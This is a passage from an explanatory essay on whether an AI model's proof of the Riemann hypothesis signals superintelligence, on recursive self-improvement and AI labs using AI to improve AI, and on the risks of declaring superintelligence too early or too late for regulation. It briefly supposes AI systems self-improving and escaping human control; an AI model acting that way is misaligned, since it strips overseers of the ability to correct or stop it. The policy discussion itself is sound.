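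Naming a sign in advance prevents people from picking it afterwards to suit an argument, but the sign may still be a poor one. People had named chess in advance too, and Deep Blue's victory turned out to be weak evidence of general intelligence. The Riemann proof is stronger evidence because Claude, unlike Deep Blue, is a general model that Anthropic also uses for AI research.

The main uncertainty is how much AI research resembles mathematics. A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in minutes. Checking whether a new training method raises a benchmark score may take weeks and many chips, and a higher score doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Kai Williams remarked in the newsletter *Understanding AI* that an AI that could prove the hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. This is a good reason to doubt that the proof shows broad superintelligence, but a weaker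 reason to dismiss Yudkowsky's warning, because an AI that can't plan a wedding might still be very good at improving AI. The remark would count against his warning if choosing research directions and running a large laboratory turned out to be more like planning a wedding than proving a theorem.

### Waiting for superintelligence, or declaring it early

Governments and companies would probably act late if they waited for everyone to agree that superintelligence had arrived, because definitions differ too much and the public evidence lags behind what companies have built. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for Good's loop.) The acceleration became clear when METR added Anthropic's unreleased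 models. At twice the old pace, models would advance as much during a two-year government debate over a definition as they used to in four years.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. Zinner reports that Anthropic recommends stricter safety measures for the whole industry than it plans for itself, because it says it cannot commit to following them alone. A company that expects its rivals to continue has less reason to slow down, even if it believes a threshold is near, so an industry-wide rule would probably have more effect than one a company sets for itself.

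Declaring superintelligence early also has risks. If officials announced that it had arrived and little changed, many people would conclude that the danger had been imaginary. Clifford Sosin's view that superintelligence is here and "kind of incremental" could easily encourage that conclusion. But the warnings were about self-improvement and loss of control, and a system that merely outscores people on tests may have brought about neither. If those dangers came later, people might take the second warning less seriously.

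An early declaration could also lead to rules that restrict the wrong systems. A law that applied to any model with a genius-level score would cover a harmless puzzle-solver and miss a specialised hacking program that had never been given an IQ test. Researchers might lose useful tools for medicine or mathematics without anyone becoming safer. Lawmakers could repeal such a law once the mistake became clear, but if they waited too long to act and people lost control of a system, they might not be able to undo the effects.
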